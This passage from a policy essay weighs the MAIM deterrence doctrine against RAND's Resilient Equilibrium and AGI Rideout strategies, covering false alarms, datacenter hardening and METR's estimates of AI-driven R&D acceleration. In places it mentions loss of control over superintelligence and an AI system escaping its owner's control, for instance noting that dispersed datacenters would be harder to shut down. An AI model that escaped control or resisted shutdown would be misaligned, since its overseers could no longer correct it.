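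Time could help more. If a recursion takes the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a government could check an alarm before acting on it. The last row of the table shows that requiring a second alarm does nearly as much good as inspections, though it misses a few more real dangers. The second alarm has to be independent of the first. If analysts mistook a cloud-computing program for a bid for dominance because of its chips, counting the chips again would repeat the mistake. If a recursion took days, as Abecassis fears, there would be no time for a second check.

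They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to a cyberattack without defining how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Courts also work with vague terms like "reasonable." Mueller sees some merit in vagueness too, because an opponent can go right up to an explicit line but might stay well away from a vaguer one.

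Vagueness acts on the state being deterred, though, and doesn't help the deterring state avoid false alarms. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, but outsiders could miss the start of a recursion or believe one had begun when it hadn't. Under a vague rule, a company doing permitted research also can't know how close to the line it looks from Beijing or Washington.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that when all other communication has failed, early escalations can themselves show a rival that it has crossed a line. This seems to be their best reply to the false-alarm problem, because a mild response makes F small. It would be tolerable to interfere with one training run by mistake, but not to bomb a datacenter.

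But sabotage works as a message only if the rival knows who sent it, and the anonymous sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja defend may look like a software bug. If the saboteur does reveal itself, then by the example's figures it will have punished a rival for ordinary work five times out of six. The rival may conclude that restraint gains it nothing, or that a larger attack is coming. Mueller advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless they are prepared for exposure and escalation.

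### Self-defense or coercion

"Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" calls the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, that other states can treat its bid as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage that bid is a proportionate way to keep some balance of power.

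A threat can be coercive and unilateral, as RAND says, and still be self-defense, because RAND's terms describe the method rather than the purpose. Coercing a government means changing its behavior by threatening it, which countries often do to defend themselves. The threat is unilateral if the other government never agreed to the rule behind it, even if the rule is a good one. The disagreement is therefore over whether the AI project under threat amounts to an attack.

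Mueller points out that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat. But sabotage would have to come earlier, perhaps at the start of a recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to last months or years. A longer recursion would leave more time to rule out a false alarm, but it would also make the danger harder to call imminent. They could reasonably answer that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives, but a government can't easily show that its last chance has come when nobody knows how long a recursion takes.

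Both sides could also claim self-defense. A government racing for superintelligence could say it was protecting itself from a rival that might get there first. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger argument when they appeal to loss of control, a danger that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

Even so, the justification can only be as good as the intelligence behind it. If a state attacks a harmless project, its victim will see that as aggression, and is unlikely to be less angry because the attacker's fear was sincere. If both governments had already agreed to a limit on recursion and a way to check it, sabotage would enforce a shared rule, and RAND's complaint about unilateral action would be much weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja want multilateral talks of this kind, but they also say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, and RAND's complaint applies fully to those forms.

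### How much of the danger comes from MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the risk of premature attacks to the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence would tempt governments to strike early in any case, and that Russia, whose own AI program is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them.

Later work by RAND researchers largely supports them on this. Mueller's chapter describes preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. Frelinger and Mueller attribute serious security risks to an all-out race in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether developing AGI could itself tempt states into war. Stokes's proposal to consider strikes also starts from the fear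 that China might reach AGI first, and that fear doesn't depend on MAIM.

A race without MAIM may be less dangerous than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose. They write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and don't cooperate. Mueller is more hopeful, arguing that leaders generally avoid risks they know to be large and that wars between states are rare despite plenty of hostility. China might be content to let the United States get to AGI first and then put the technology to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. A doctrine of sabotage could do more harm if the race would otherwise be calm.

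MAIM's agreed escalation ladders, inspections and remote datacenters would remove some of the dangers of such a race. None of these measures logically requires a threat of sabotage, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat gives them one.

The threat of sabotage would create new dangers. A leader who has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion loses face by ignoring an alarm, even a false one. MAIM also asks states to leave their datacenters open to attack. Mueller observes that when an attack takes little effort, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. Keeping sabotage easy therefore makes it more tempting to attack on weak evidence. He also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for it, since an insecure rival may believe the boast. But MAIM works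 only if governments believe something similar. Teaching them to see a rival's success as a threat to their survival raises M and makes them more willing to attack on an unreliable alarm.

Slowing the race could also add to the risk by prolonging the uncertainty before AGI arrives. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that this long period of uncertainty is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. If each period in the example is a month, each side would have about six false alarms in five years of ordinary intelligence and twelve in ten. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. His objection is serious because a hurried project is more likely to go out of control. Delay would then be worth some additional false alarms, if governments could get through them without a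 war.

Inspections would make that much easier, but they would probably come late. A government can threaten sabotage on its own, whereas inspections need its rival's consent, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to produce eventually. Until then, both governments would have only ordinary intelligence to guide their use of the threat, and they would interpret it nervously if the threat had frightened them.

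## What the RAND authors proposed instead

Two of the RAND authors have since proposed ways to make the AI race safer without threats of sabotage. MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to attack, but both authors want them to be hard to attack, so that a frightened government has less to gain from acting on a false alarm. Which policy is wiser depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could shift power from one state to another.

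In his September 2025 chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller described three ways a country could keep others from attacking its AGI projects. It could protect them with defenses, concealment or spare capacity, so that an attack would probably fail. It could threaten to retaliate, though that does little against a saboteur it can't identify. Or it could reassure its rival through openness or shared technology, so that the rival would prefer to leave the projects alone. MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, whereas Mueller aimed to prevent them. The strategies he and Mazarr proposed in 2026 combine his three options in different proportions.

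### Resilient Equilibrium

In his early 2026 essay, Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would start by formally promising not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and he treats them as a base for further measures. For example, the two countries could work together to stop terrorists from designing biological weapons with AI. They could also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others.

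Such a pledge would be easy to break, but it would remove one of MAIM's dangers, because a leader who has promised restraint can ignore a doubtful alarm without losing face. Diplomacy has become a little easier since Mazarr wrote. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Mazarr also wants much better intelligence on AI, which he expects to become more important than intelligence on foreign armies. Analysts would follow China's progress, watch for misuse and loss of control, and work out who was behind an attack. MAIM needs good intelligence too, but a false alarm under MAIM can lead to sabotage, while under Mazarr's strategy it would more likely lead to extra spending or awkward talks with China.

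Meanwhile, the United States would keep investing in AI and its use to avoid falling decisively behind, though Mazarr thinks that is very unlikely anyway. Both countries can achieve this goal at the same time, whereas they couldn't both have a commanding lead. But the approach works only while small gaps stay small. If progress compounded quickly, a country would have to race to keep up.

The most important part of the strategy is resilience. Mazarr would disperse AI infrastructure, defend it and build in spare capacity. He would also prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents, with stronger cybersecurity, public training and services that keep running when damaged. He emphasizes resilience because he expects the dangers to be separate incidents, such as a homemade pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid. Few of them would come from a rival great power, so a strike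 on a Chinese datacenter would usually not prevent them.

The strategy still includes threats. Mazarr wants each country to keep enough means of retaliation that no one could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence. But countries would be retaliating against an attack, not a research project, and attacks are usually much easier to recognize. The victim of a covert cyberattack might still not know who did it.

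Two of Mazarr's recommendations conflict. He wants governments to be open about their intentions and to learn as much as they can about each other's programs, but he also suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure. If both countries hid theirs, each would know less about the other and false alarms would become more common. Thick walls, backup power and air defenses protect a datacenter without hiding it, so they seem to fit the rest of his strategy better.

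### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. Riding out an attack was risky in the early Cold War, when much of the American bomber force sat on a limited number of air bases and a surprise attack could have destroyed it. Submarines and buried missiles later made waiting much safer.

Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published on 27 April 2026, prioritizes avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keeping as many options open as possible afterwards.

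The RAND authors think it unwise to stake national security on a sprint to AGI. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review of their paper, lists five assumptions they think such a sprint relies on: the United States would get there first, the advantages would come quickly, those advantages would last, rivals would refrain from preventive attacks, and society would cope with the disruption. If the assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five held would be about 33 percent.

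Rideout would protect AI infrastructure by hardening, dispersing and duplicating it, and would also protect the people who work on AI. The United States would develop defenses against new AI-enabled weapons to make rivals less tempted to use them. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller propose two new bodies for this work, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate them.

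The reviewer finds a contradiction in this plan. Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is nearing AGI, yet they expect the new intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The problem seems less serious than the reviewer suggests. A new cyberweapon or drone system is a more definite thing to look for than a threshold nobody has defined, and a mistake does much less harm. If the center raises a false alarm, the government wastes money on a defense it didn't need, so it can reasonably respond to evidence far too weak to justify sabotage.

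The reviewer's doubts about cost are harder to dismiss. Frelinger and Mueller describe Rideout as relatively cheap, but duplicate sites and new agencies would take money and engineers away from AI development. Private companies would have to bear part of that burden and might resist. The reviewer also raises the deeper problem that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country could get through the transition with its infrastructure intact and still be too far behind to catch up.

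Frelinger and Mueller don't claim that Rideout would win the race, and they don't intend it to slow AI progress. Rideout would therefore provide no extra time to make AI safe, although fear of losing control of a superintelligence is one of the main reasons for MAIM. Resilient Equilibrium addresses that fear only slightly better, by including work on alignment and control among its many resilience measures. Both strategies are incomplete for anyone who considers loss of control the greatest danger, even if they make war less likely.

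### When hardening helps

The MAIM paper compares fortified datacenters to missile defenses, which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. Similarly, a state whose datacenters nobody could sabotage might pursue dominance without fear of interruption. Mazarr and the Rideout authors instead compare fortified datacenters to the silos and submarines that protected the missiles.

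The Cold War therefore offers a precedent for each side, since defending cities weakened the enemy's ability to retaliate and protecting missiles did not. A datacenter could resemble either, depending on what its owner could do with it. If the owner might use it to disarm or subjugate other countries, those countries have good reason to want it vulnerable. If it can give the owner only an advantage they could tolerate, protecting it does them little harm and removes a temptation to attack.

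The dispute is also about timing, because fortification takes time and a rival can often anticipate it. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival's project will turn out to be dangerous. Attacking loses the government 100 units whether or not it works, and an attack today has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. If the government waits a year, it will know whether the project is dangerous and will still have time to attack. The table shows the average benefit of each choice compared with never attacking. A zero for waiting means that the government would not attack even if it found that the project was dangerous.

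| Damage a dangerous project would do | Attack now | Wait, if the project stays exposed | Wait, if hardening cuts the chance of success to 30% | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −62 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 200 | −36 | 24 | 0 | Prevents an attack |
| 500 | 60 | 120 | 20 | Brings the attack forward |

If the damage is 200, hardening prevents an attack. If it is 500, the prospect of hardening leads the government to attack now instead of waiting for better evidence, even though the project is probably harmless. In this example the effect reverses at a damage of about 313, roughly three times the cost of an attack.

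RAND's authors are therefore right about hardening if governments expect to be able to live with a rival's success, but the MAIM paper is right if they expect that success to be catastrophic and can still prevent it. If fortification is as slow as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a frightened rival would have a long time to strike before the work was finished. Hardening would be safest if it began before either government was frightened enough to strike. Even then, Beijing might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance, as the anonymous reviewer warns.

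What a government protects also matters. A rival has little reason to fear better defenses for hospitals or power grids, and even a supporter of MAIM could accept those. Frontier datacenters are the difficult case, because dispersing them and giving them backup power could make it harder for a foreign government to attack them, but also harder to shut down an AI system that had escaped its owner's control.

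### How suddenly power could shift

Mazarr thinks a rival's progress would be survivable because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. He thinks some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI makes discoveries quickly, people still have to validate them and factories have to produce the goods. He also expects several technical approaches to contribute, including some unlike today's language models. Delaney is less certain about the pace but also argues that a transition lasting months or years would give rivals time to respond.

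Some of the best recent evidence on the pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

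Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

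This weakens Mazarr's premise but doesn't refute it. At twice the old pace of progress, a six-month lead is worth one year of progress at the old pace, compared with five years after a tenfold speed-up. A rival could probably accept a one-year gap, but the pace may keep rising. As an illustration, if it doubled every year from now on, it would reach ten times the old pace in a little over two years.

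METR's estimate also covers only one company, while the balance of power depends on the gap between countries. If Chinese developers sped up by the same amount, a six-month lead would represent more progress than before but would still be six months. The estimate is also limited to tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to AI's performance on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, which is the sort of unevenness Mazarr predicts.

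METR's experience supports RAND more clearly on the difficulty of recognizing danger. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen that evidence, but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. It would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A foreign intelligence service would probably do worse without the company's invitation or help.

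Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and it was hard to tell when the company had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A company can sensibly take precautions because of a forecast, but a government that attacked a datacenter on the same grounds would be starting a conflict over models that didn't exist yet.

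Kapoor and his co-authors expect gradual change for a different reason. They accept that AI will be transformative but argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. If a country's power comes mainly from its economy, their argument strongly supports Mazarr's, because businesses and government agencies take years to reorganize. CNAS similarly points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

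The argument is weaker for software weapons. A government that used AI to find flaws in a rival's computer networks could exploit them long before the rest of its economy had adapted to AI. Progress in laboratories could therefore speed up dramatically while most of society changed slowly, with the sudden danger concentrated in a few fields such as cyberwarfare. Mazarr's resilience measures suit that situation fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to become central to managing AI risk, and call it the most neglected defense today. But the measures would have to be in place before the weapon was ready, and a society that adapts slowly to AI may also be slow to build defenses against it.

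### What governments might do

Even if Mazarr is right about the technology, leaders may not share his view. He acknowledges that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he expects leaders on all sides to notice that progress is gradual. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. This creates a dilemma, according to the newsletter, because officials who learn how powerful AI could become may also become more willing to attack.

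RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants discussed what to recommend to the American president. They were interested in destabilizing options because they believed in a first-mover advantage. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their choices, so this is weak evidence of what a real government would do. The exercise does suggest that the beliefs Mueller worries about can influence a discussion even when no superintelligence exists.

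The policy debate in Washington has not settled on restraint. CNAS wants officials to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI program in a simulated crisis, to work out when it would make sense and what form it could take. The recommendation is only to study intervention, with physical force as one possibility, but an AI-generated press digest, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presented it as a proposal for strikes. CNAS also advises the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if a country in second place could still recover, as the RAND authors believe.

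But preparing to intervene would make Mazarr's pledge harder to believe. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. A Chinese government that sees AGI this way has little reason to attack American datacenters, but it might find one if it learned that Washington was rehearsing ways to stop China's program.
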